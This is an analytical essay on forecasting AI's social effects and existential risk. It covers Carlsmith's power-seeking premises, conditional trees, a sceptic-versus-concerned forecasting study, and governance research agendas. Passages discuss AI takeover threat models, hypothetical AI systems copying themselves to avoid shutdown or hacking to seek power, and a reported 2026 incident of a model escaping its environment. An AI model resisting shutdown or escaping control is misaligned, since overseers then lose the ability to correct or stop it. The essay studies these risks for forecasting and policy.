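Suppose a government wants to know the chance that employment will fall sharply by 2045. Forecasters agree that it is 5 per cent if high-level machine intelligence does not arrive by 2040. If it does arrive, some say 10 per cent and others 70 per cent, because they disagree about how employers, voters and courts would respond. With a 50 per cent chance of arrival, the overall chance is between

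0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075

and

0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.375

If the forecasters learned for certain that the machines would arrive by 2040, their forecasts would range from 10 to 70 per cent, twice as wide a range as before. They would disagree more about employment despite having a perfect forecast of capability, because their disagreement is about what happens if the machines arrive. If they learned instead that the machines would not arrive, they would all say 5 per cent.

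The government would still be better off knowing, because it could stop preparing for a future without such machines and spend the time on unemployment insurance. For some decisions, a capability forecast is nearly enough by itself. For example, a government would want safeguards in place before anyone sold an AI system that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, so it would want to know when that capability was likely to appear.

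Price forecasts can also be useful, even if capability stops improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold each year. If costs kept falling fourfold a year, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $240,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. A school or a criminal could then afford work that only a large company can afford now. Such a forecast could be a better guide to who will use AI than a more precise benchmark score.

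For most other social effects, forecasters are missing information about people. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks that suited it, but substantially worse work on tasks that didn't. To predict both results, a forecaster who knew GPT-4's average ability would also have needed to know which tasks managers would give it and whether the consultants would notice its mistakes.

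Studies like this can improve forecasts for the next few years. They will be a poorer guide after that if, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, more capable systems speed up their own deployment, for example by redesigning a hospital's procedures instead of waiting for managers to do it. Researchers can begin to test this by measuring whether the delay between a new capability and its common use gets shorter with each generation of AI systems. A shrinking delay would make the suggestion more convincing, while a constant one would give forecasters less reason to expect faster adoption of later systems.

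## Splitting the question into premises, causal models and early signs

The employment forecast above combined two estimates, the chance that high-level machines arrive and the chance of job losses if they do. Forecasters can split a question into more parts, hoping that each will be easier to judge than the whole. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, split the question of whether AI systems will permanently take power from humanity into six premises and gave a probability for each.

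### Six premises and their product

The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Everything the premises describe has to happen by 2070.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability of all premises so far |
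|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 0.40 | 0.208 |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.135 |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
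| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The 0.40 probability of permanent loss of power is conditional on AI systems having already done as much damage as about six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith thought the situation would look dire by then, but that the world might still recover. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. He considers only unintended loss of power, because he thinks that sharing power with AI systems might be right if people chose it knowingly.

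The product is about 5 per cent. Someone slightly more worried than Carlsmith might add 0.10 to every figure, stopping at 1 for the last:

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1 = 0.127

That is about 13 per cent, two and a half times the original answer. Subtracting 0.10 from every figure gives 1.6 per cent. Few people can reliably tell a 40 per cent chance from a 50 per cent chance of something that has never happened, so the product is much less certain than two decimal places suggest. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, his answer ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. His central estimate also varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

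In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. He had never meant the original figure as a precise forecast, and he thought the premises were too vague for a prediction market. But he preferred numbers to phrases such as "significant risk", because other people could then say which numbers they would change. He also had general reasons to distrust his conclusion, since detailed visions of the future are usually wrong and most of the people he discussed AI with were already worried about it.

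### Whether long chains make the answer too low

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that this method tends to produce low answers whatever the subject. People who want to sound reasonable avoid extreme probabilities. If they give each step about 50 per cent, three steps multiply to 12.5 per cent and six to 1.6 per cent. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two, and Soares suspects that it came mostly from the method. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

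The multiplication itself is correct if each figure properly takes account of the earlier ones. The danger is that people underestimate how closely the premises are connected. Suppose three premises depend on whether governments turn out to be careless or careful, which are equally likely, and have no other connection. Each premise has a 90 per cent chance of being true if governments are careless and a 10 per cent chance if they are careful. Considered alone, each has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5 per cent. But the chance that all three are true is

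0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

The correct conditional figures are 0.50, 0.82 and 0.89, and their product is also 0.365. If the first premise comes true, governments are probably careless, so the other premises are likely to come true too. A forecaster who doesn't fully imagine that world will leave the later figures too low.

Two people who assessed Carlsmith's premises provide some evidence that this happens. Soares's figures implied a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe with three premises and 69 per cent with six. In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Ben Garfinkel reports that his figures multiplied to 0.4 per cent, although he would have guessed a couple of per cent. He and Carlsmith both accepted that the number of steps might have biased the estimate downward.

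Carlsmith had also tried a version with three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 per cent. The product was again about 5 per cent. This is weak evidence that his answer didn't simply depend on the number of premises, because he already knew his first answer and tried to keep the two versions consistent.

Carlsmith's main reply is that some conclusions do require many things to happen. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you should get a very low probability. Forecasters need to divide an argument where its real uncertainties are. If a hidden cause connects several premises, they should make that cause a premise. Carlsmith thinks the argument about AI has at least three separate parts: powerful systems arrive, making them safe is hard, and people fail to do it.

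Soares also objected that Carlsmith had made catastrophe depend on many conditions, when survival might depend on many conditions instead. To survive, people might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. If these have chances of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of all three is only 22.5 per cent. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three, since a mediocre research community could still solve an easy problem. If people had a 30 per cent chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, their total chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46 per cent, which is twice the chance if all three conditions were necessary.

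### Routes that the chain leaves out

Multiplying the premises' probabilities can also give too low a figure, because the outcome could happen even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith acknowledges that this makes his figure a lower bound. Someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity when there was little incentive to, or release one by accident. People might also find a safe design and then fail to use it properly. He suggests adding a percentage point or two for such cases.

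In his reply to Soares, he doubted that they made up more than half the total risk. If they made up half, his estimate would rise from 5 to 10 per cent. So even a modest allowance for other routes can raise the estimate as much as adding 0.10 to several premises.

But listing alternatives has its own bias. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, making an event look likely by naming many ways it could happen. Suppose there are five independent routes to a disaster, each with a 2 per cent chance. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent. A forecaster reluctant to go below 10 per cent for any route would get 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. This reluctance to use extreme figures raises the estimate for a list of alternatives, although it lowers the estimate for a chain of steps that must all happen.

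A forecaster can test for both biases by estimating the same outcome as a chain, as a list of routes and as a single judgement. Agreement would be mildly reassuring. If the answers were 2, 15 and 40 per cent, she would know that her estimate depended heavily on how she divided the question.

### Finding where two people disagree

Even when multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives an unreliable result, the probabilities people assign to each premise can show what they disagree about. Carlsmith and Soares both gave probabilities for the three-premise version.

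| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Dangerous but attractive systems are much easier to build than safe ones | 35% | 95% |
| Dangerous systems in use cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | about 5% | 77% |

Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. His figure is 1.3 times as high for when the systems arrive and 4.75 times as high for what happens after people start using dangerous ones. If Carlsmith accepted Soares's figure for when the systems arrive, his own total would rise only to about 6 per cent. To get much closer to agreement, they would have to discuss how hard it is to build safe systems and how society would respond to unsafe ones.

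Soares thought an AI that could do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be close to one that could kill everyone, so there might be no smaller disaster to learn from. If there were one, he expected people to fail to learn from it, as he thought they had failed to learn from COVID-19 about the danger of laboratory research on dangerous viruses. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling but pointed to the strong public reaction against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He thought an AI attack that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and even threats of war against countries that built large computer clusters. He was also considering changing his fifth premise to reflect a closer connection between a trillion-dollar disaster and a complete loss of human power.

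Other readers disagreed even more. Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised arguments for an intelligence explosion, put the total at 0.00002 per cent, according to the comments under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Soares's total is nearly four million times as high. Writing down premises evidently doesn't make people agree, and no average of the two figures would be much use to a government.

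Splitting the question into premises can also help researchers decide what evidence to look for. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, including the claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test existing systems for that knowledge, even though they can't test whether AI will have disempowered humanity by 2070.

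### Diagrams of the whole debate

A chain puts claims in one order, but a single claim may affect several others. Modeling Transformative AI Risks, a project that published a summary report in 2022, tried to map these connections. It expanded an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah into a set of linked models, with arrows from each claim to the claims it affects.

The diagrams begin with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence. Arrows lead from these to possible ways of building high-level machine intelligence, and then to how quickly it might improve. Other parts cover whether trained systems would develop aims of their own, how safety research might help, and how people might lose control. Tracing the arrows backwards shows that an argument about the speed of progress may be an argument about whether human evolution is a good guide to machine learning. Someone who changed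 their mind about that analogy would have to reconsider their views in several parts of the diagrams.

The project's software could accept probabilities, but good ones are hard to supply. If a claim depends on five others that are each either true or false, a full model needs the claim's probability under each of 32 combinations. With ten, it needs 1,024 probabilities. A modeller can save work by assuming that the inputs act separately, but that may hide the kind of connection that makes long chains misleading. Some of the claims, such as the claim that evolution was a good analogy, also have no observable outcome, so people can't learn from past answers how far to trust their probabilities.

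### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to avoid these problems by concentrating on the few connections that matter most. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three highly skilled general forecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The interviewers then asked which earlier events would substantially change that probability. Each event had to have at least a 10 per cent chance of happening, sometimes assuming that an earlier event on the tree had happened.

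The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with rules for deciding the result. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their view of extinction would change depending on whether it happened. These estimates let the researchers rank the questions by how much the forecasters would learn from each answer.

The arithmetic is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10 per cent. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that testers will catch an AI system copying itself to avoid shutdown by 2030. This would raise her estimate to 30 per cent, and its absence would lower it to 5 per cent. Her figures are consistent because

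0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10

If she had said that its absence would leave her at 10 per cent, the sum would have been 0.14, and she would have had to revise at least one of her estimates. People often forget that if an event would worry them, its not happening should reassure them at least a little.

Her average change of mind is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5, or 8 percentage points. Here are two other signs for comparison.

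| Sign by 2030 | Chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not | Average change | Value compared with certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system copies itself to avoid shutdown | 20% | 30% | 5% | 8 points | 11% |
| AI causes a disaster that kills a million people | 1% | 60% | 9.5% | 1 point | 2.8% |
| AI passes a famous test | 50% | 12% | 8% | 2 points | 0.4% |

The disaster would change her mind the most, but it is a poor sign to wait for because she is very unlikely to see it. The famous test is likely enough to happen, but neither result would change her mind much.

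The last column averages the squares of the changes, which gives large changes more weight. This average is how much she should expect the answer to improve her forecast under the squared-error scoring rule described earlier. For the self-copying system, it is 0.2 × 20² + 0.8 × 5², or 100. If an infallible source told her now whether the catastrophe would happen, it would be 0.1 × 90² + 0.9 × 10², or 900, so she should expect the sign to improve her forecast 11 per cent as much. The disaster ranks above the famous test on this measure but below it on the simple average. The self-copying system ranks first on both, but someone ranking less informative signs has to decide how much large changes matter.

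McCaslin and colleagues likewise report each question's value as a percentage of the maximum possible. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding badly, scored 6.3 per cent. The best of the popular questions from forecasting platforms scored 0.28 per cent, and one about machines reaching human-level intelligence scored 0.14 per cent. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

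The result would probably be less impressive if the questions were judged for another purpose, since people on forecasting platforms often choose questions because they care about the answers, rather than to learn about extinction in 2100. There were also only eight forecasters, and they had to make quick judgements about tiny probabilities many decades ahead. But the difference is large enough to suggest that popular questions are a poor guide to what would change these forecasters' minds.

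One of the best signs concerned society directly. It was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something such as freeze the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's population for over a year, or stop at least 5 per cent of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. It scored 3.6 per cent. Unlike a test score, such an event would be evidence about how institutions behave once they rely on AI.

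Another question was whether, by 2050, developers would have to try to disable or destroy a costly AI system after it sought power, for example by hacking or spreading copies of itself. The exact wording matters for events like OpenAI's pause in August 2026, when it stopped training advanced models after a model escaped its closed environment. Pausing training is different from trying to destroy a model, so people could agree on what happened and still disagree about the answer.

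The method takes a lot of work, because someone has to conduct the interviews, write the rules and collect conditional forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues suggest holding shorter interviews that produce one or two questions each, or using language models for some of the tasks.

### What sceptical and concerned forecasters learned from each other

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger dispute. If people disagree about AI mainly because they expect different events in the next few years, finding the right cruxes should let them predict when they will start to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in a study published in full in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and summarised in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The study followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters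 had failed to agree.

The researchers recruited 11 people who were sceptical about existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists. The researchers found them through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

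| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median chance of AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Median year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups' estimates barely changed, and many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they had changed theirs. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the groups' continued disagreement, because each could summarise the other's case well.

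Participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, while several more years without one would reassure the concerned group. Yet the answer to one of the top questions would close the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about 1.2 points on average, or roughly 5 per cent. Answers about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress would narrow it even less.

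The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree this much probably could not have found a single question that would bring them together, because otherwise they would already disagree less. But one question can sometimes settle a large disagreement. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 50 per cent if some event happens by 2030 and 1 per cent if it does not. One thinks the event has a 90 per cent chance, and the other 5 per cent. Their estimates of the risk are about 45 and 3.5 per cent, but they will agree in 2030, when they know whether the event has happened. The study found few signs of this kind of disagreement. Its participants mostly differed about what would follow from the events, or about what would happen long after 2030.

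The table's rows on powerful AI and its influence are consistent with that. Both groups thought AI would very probably surpass people at most cognitive work this century, but their estimates of when it would run the world were 405 years apart. Some sceptics expected physical abilities to matter, or a long tail of jobs to keep needing people. When the question covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the gap narrowed, with the sceptics at 30 per cent and the concerned at 40 per cent. A large part of the dispute was therefore about how soon severe harm might come.

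The groups also began from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the extinctions that often followed humans' arrival on a continent. The concerned also put more trust in arguments with several steps, which sceptics thought were a poor way to forecast.

A reader of the summary defended the concerned group on this point, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another answered that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument is weak. The point about forecasting records would be more convincing if they covered similar questions. Superforecasters had already underestimated AI's progress on tests, and nobody has a record of forecasting existential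 catastrophes. But the concerned participants' views are not independent evidence, since the researchers found these participants through networks where such views are common.

For both groups, one very informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. Taking peers' views into account can be sensible, because other people may notice things one has missed. It could also keep a whole group wrong for years if each member waited for the others to change their minds first.

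### Work since the study

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) have since published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle saying that it explores the limits of adversarial collaboration. Sarma and colleagues observe more generally that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI. They want forecasters to establish whether each dispute is about facts, theories or values.

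Giving everyone the same list of questions may not achieve this. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people who disagree often divide the world up differently. In the study, the concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers could make AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. It might be better for each side to put its own probabilities into the other's model. If a sceptic filled in a concerned forecaster's model and still got 0.1 per cent, the two could look for the probabilities that made the difference. If she got 10 per cent, she would have to explain why she rejected the model.

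Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast the extinction question and four of the most informative early signs from the interviews. Participants also estimate the risk of extinction with and without each sign, so researchers can see how a much larger group connects the signs to extinction. Metaculus had earlier worked with the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, on four possible states of the world in 2030. Professional forecasters and subject specialists used these scenarios to look for policies that would reduce existential risk from misaligned AI. The results are more useful to a government than forecasts of signs, because a government can adopt the policies.

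Most of the questions in the study of sceptical and concerned forecasters will resolve in 2030. Suppose someone now trusts the two groups equally and averages their final estimates, which gives about 10 per cent. If the events of 2030 are three times as likely on the concerned group's view of AI as on the sceptics', she should give the groups weights of 75 and 25 per cent, which raises her estimate to 15 per cent. If the events are three times as likely on the sceptics' view, her estimate falls to about 5 per cent. But this calculation assumes that evidence about which group is right about 2030 is equally good evidence about which is right about 2100. If the groups mainly disagree about what happens after AI becomes powerful, she should change her estimate by less.

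## Research agendas on the consequences for society

Researchers who built conditional trees started from a definite question, whether AI would cause extinction before 2100. Researchers have not agreed what to ask about most of the social effects of superintelligence. Carrick Flynn, who managed work on AI strategy at the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed Oxford research centre, thought this was the main obstacle in the field. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017), he warned that most people who wanted to help, including very talented ones, could not yet contribute directly because the questions were too entangled and ill-defined.

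One of his examples is whether a country should have a national AI laboratory. The answer depends on whether rival countries would respond by racing, whether one laboratory would be more careful than several, and who would control it. A lawyer or an economist could study any of these questions, but would have trouble starting on the original one.

Flynn called the missing work disentanglement research, which separates and defines the questions in an area that has no agreed concepts or methods. He expected it to produce questions that specialists could answer, and he expected their answers to lead to policies. Until then, he advised against most concrete proposals, because a law is hard to reverse soon after it passes and an arms race is easier to start than to stop.

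He could not say what makes people good at this work, and knew no reliable sign of talent except past success. He thought good disentanglement was easy to recognise afterwards, even for people who could not do it themselves. That seems too optimistic, because a set of questions can look clear and still leave out what matters. A better test would be whether outsiders can answer the questions, and whether the answers change what anyone does.

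One reply to Flynn is that AI strategy depends on governments, companies and universities, and people understand such complex institutions from experience rather than theory. Someone who had worked in a health service for years might refute in minutes most of the hypotheses that clever outsiders had about it. The history of AI screening for diabetic eye disease supports this. An outsider would probably have asked about the algorithm's accuracy, but the main obstacles included cost and scheduling. Experience has limits too, because even a hospital manager who knows what delays a new machine today has never seen a hospital where machines do most of the thinking.

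Flynn's post is now labeled "No longer endorsed", but the problem it described remains. *Advanced AI governance*, a later literature review, still aims to "help disentangle and consolidate the field".

### Dafoe's map of the field

Flynn had told readers to expect a broad research agenda from his institute. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) divides the subject into three clusters and compares them to the problems of building a city. Work on the technical landscape is like studying the price and strength of steel. Work on AI politics is like studying what developers, residents and businesses want and how they might harm one another. Work on ideal governance is like planning the best city they could build together.

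Dafoe assumes that AI will probably become superhuman at most important tasks this century. He counts AI as transformative if it could radically change welfare, wealth or power, which is a lower threshold than change on the scale of the industrial revolution. He concentrates on extreme risks because they often need early attention and markets are less likely to deal with them, but he does not claim that they are likely. One such risk is a dictatorship that surveillance and autonomous weapons make very hard to overthrow. Another is competition that repeatedly forces people to give up what they value to keep up with rivals.

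He starts by asking whether progress will be rapid and broad, because much of the other work depends on the answer. If AI became superhuman at nearly everything at once, it would be pointless to study which abilities will come first. But the order would matter a great deal if, for example, reliable lie detection came ten years before AI that could plan a war.

Dafoe gives several reasons why progress might jump. One is that AI needs several inputs, and plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. In his simplest example, progress is

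f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z)

so it is only as high as the lowest input. Suppose X is data, Y is hardware and Z is algorithms. If X is 0 while Y and Z are both 1, progress is 0. When someone supplies the data and X rises to 1, progress rises to 1 as well. Anyone who had watched only the results would have seen nothing for years and then a leap, but anyone who had measured the inputs would have known that two of the three were ready. This is a good piece of disentanglement, because it turns a vague question about sudden progress into a search for the scarce input.

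The search is still hard. Dafoe recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, but the two built their first aeroplane in 1903.

Progress since 2018 has been broad but uneven. The same language models write programs, translate and answer medical questions, yet the consultants who used GPT-4 did worse on tasks that didn't suit it. So it still makes sense to study the order in which abilities arrive. Dafoe also asked readers to imagine a leading laboratory that expected to develop superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, perhaps in cyber-operations or AI research itself, but did not know which would come first. That scenario looks less hypothetical now that AI companies publish figures on how much of their own research AI does.

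Dafoe deliberately doesn't rank his questions. He suggests choosing ones that are important, tractable, neglected and suited to the researcher, and says the simplest rule is to start with whichever interests you most. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he likewise advises people to consider their own background and interests instead of looking for the single most valuable problem. This is sensible advice for researchers, who would neglect the other questions if they all chose the top one. But it doesn't help a foundation decide which five projects to fund. The foundation could ask which answers would change the most important decisions, as the Forecasting Research Institute asked which early signs would change a forecast. Even a rough ranking would give critics specific judgments to dispute.

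### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), from Forethought, is an agenda for a world in which AI systems can do almost all the thinking that research requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this within two decades, perhaps much sooner, and argue that a century of technological progress would then probably take less than ten years.

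To show what a century of change in a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine everything from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier course. Because people would not think any faster, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the decade to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

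They estimate that the total research AI systems could do grows about 25-fold a year, because each year the systems become ten times as efficient and companies have 2.5 times as much hardware to run them on. The number of human researchers, adjusted for quality, grows by about 4 per cent a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research would therefore grow far faster than it ever has.

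To convert research into technology, they use an equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ, which allows for duplicated work, at 0.75 and β, which allows for discoveries getting harder, at 2.4. If research effort grows at 4 per cent a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year. Fitting a century of that growth into a decade would require research effort to double roughly every year, or grow about a thousandfold in total.

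In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer train larger models, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten millionfold in a decade. They calculate that this would bring more than 300 years of progress.

Research needs laboratories and experiments as well as thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by writing research effort as C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical work and equipment. They add a margin and conclude that thinking might have to grow ten-thousandfold instead of a thousandfold, which is still far less than ten-millionfold.

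But this formula assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment. Suppose research effort were instead

S = 1 / (0.7/C + 0.3/P)

If C and P both start at 1, the two formulas give the same result for the present and similar results for a little more thinking, but very different results for a lot more. With P fixed at 1, one of them caps S at 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however much AI systems think. Research would then go at most 3.3^0.75, or about 2.5, times as fast as today. Nobody has data on what ten million times as much thinking would do, so the choice between these formulas is largely a guess.

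MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could choose better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also expect robots to build more laboratories and factories, and point out that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. The point about robots is their most convincing, because the limit of 3.3 applies only while P is fixed. In a footnote they consider another model, in which extra research effort adds less and less because many experiments have to be done in sequence. Growth in that model would still be about 13 times as fast as now, but this figure leaves out the rising difficulty of discovery, and they concede that including it makes the case less clear. A century of progress in a decade is therefore a serious possibility, though these calculations don't show that it is more likely than not.

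Their definition of progress also averages over all fields, so they say a century of progress could include none in medicine if mathematics, computer science and a few other fields advanced enough. A decade like that would feel very different from one that brought penicillin, the contraceptive pill and the jet aircraft. A minister would need to know which fields would speed up, and she couldn't work that out from the average.

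MacAskill and Moorhouse define a grand challenge as any development whose handling could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Their list includes AI takeover, new weapons, extreme concentration of power, lock-in of values, the treatment of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space, damage to public reasoning, new competitive pressures, the use of abundance, and unknown unknowns. By including the last category, they sensibly admit that the list is incomplete, but it gives researchers no specific problem to study.

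The list is less useful than their question about which challenges people can leave to a superintelligence that shares their aims. Robot armies, for example, are a challenge that should not wait. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and an army of obedient machines would remove that check. If a country waits for a superintelligence to design safeguards, someone might already control such an army by then. Rivals also have more reason to agree to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead.

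Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* suggests that early decisions about space, for example about mining on the Moon, could set precedents for how distant galaxies are divided. Forethought has three scholars working on space governance for six months, and hopes they will find out whether the subject matters yet. This is a modest result so far, but it is what one would want from a research agenda, because Forethought is investigating a doubtful topic on a small scale and could still decide to drop it.

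### The economists' nine challenges

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, also list nine grand challenges: growth, innovation, who receives the income, who holds the power to decide, economic relations between states, the flow of information, safety, people's well-being and the transition itself. Economists already have models for several of these, so they have less work to do in separating the problems from one another. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the follow-up volume from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, contains sixteen studies of what would happen to an economy if machines could think as well as people or better. The results are conditional forecasts, so readers can use them without agreeing on when such machines will arrive.

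*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reports that Korinek and Suh have described transitions to AGI in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse. One economy could go through more than one of these. Suppose a firm sells a report for $200. The report takes nine hours of analysis and an hour with the client, and the firm pays people $20 an hour for both. If AI then does the analysis for $1 an hour, the firm could pay up to $191 for the hour with the client. The wage would stay below $191 because competition would lower the price of reports and former analysts would compete for the remaining work, but it could still rise well above $20. If AI later learned to handle the client for $1 an hour too, firms would not pay people much more than that for the same work.

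High wages in 2030 would therefore be poor evidence about wages in 2045. Measuring how much work AI still cannot do, and whether that amount is shrinking, would be more informative.

Economists also disagree about whether AI's effect on productivity will stay small. Acemoglu estimates a modest effect. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson describe a "J-curve", in which companies first spend heavily on reorganising and training while measured productivity hardly grows, and the gains come later. Most executives in the 2026 survey said AI had not yet affected their firm's productivity, which is consistent with both views. Researchers could test the two views by checking whether productivity grows most over the next few years at the firms that spent most on reorganising.

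In these models, greater safety means giving up some growth. Jones has studied the trade-off between faster growth and a risk of extinction, and Acemoglu and Lensman show that it can be best to adopt a technology gradually when nobody knows how much harm it will do. Such models make the trade-off explicit, but they can't be used to estimate the probability of extinction, and forecasters disagree enormously about that probability.

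*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites "AI's use of knowledge in society", a chapter of the NBER volume. The chapter's title recalls Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay on why central planners cannot gather the knowledge that millions of people hold separately. If AI could gather it, very large companies and governments might work better, and power might become more concentrated. Another chapter, Restrepo's "We Won't Be Missed", is about work and growth in a world with AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites Restrepo's chapter, so the volume has found readers outside economics, though a citation doesn't show that it has changed any policy.

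### MIRI's four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains about 400 questions. Most are grouped by four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, instead of by subject. In the first, countries build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually use it. In another, the United States races to build superintelligence and control it alone. In a third, governments continue with light regulation, and in the last, countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage.

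The team rates the danger in each scenario as follows.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The team believes that AI companies are likely to build superintelligence soon, and that the default result is loss of control and probably extinction. The ranking doesn't depend on that premise, which many readers reject. Even without the column for loss of control, the off switch is at least as safe as every alternative in each remaining column. It matters more that the people who made the ratings already favoured a halt, and that the ratings leave out benefits. The team does list slower benefits as a drawback of halting, but someone who expected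 AI to cure her disease within five years might give that drawback more weight than a medium risk of war.

The scenarios do help with disentanglement. They break Flynn's question about a national laboratory into narrower ones, including how to measure America's lead in AI, which a specialist could start work on now, and how the project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous.

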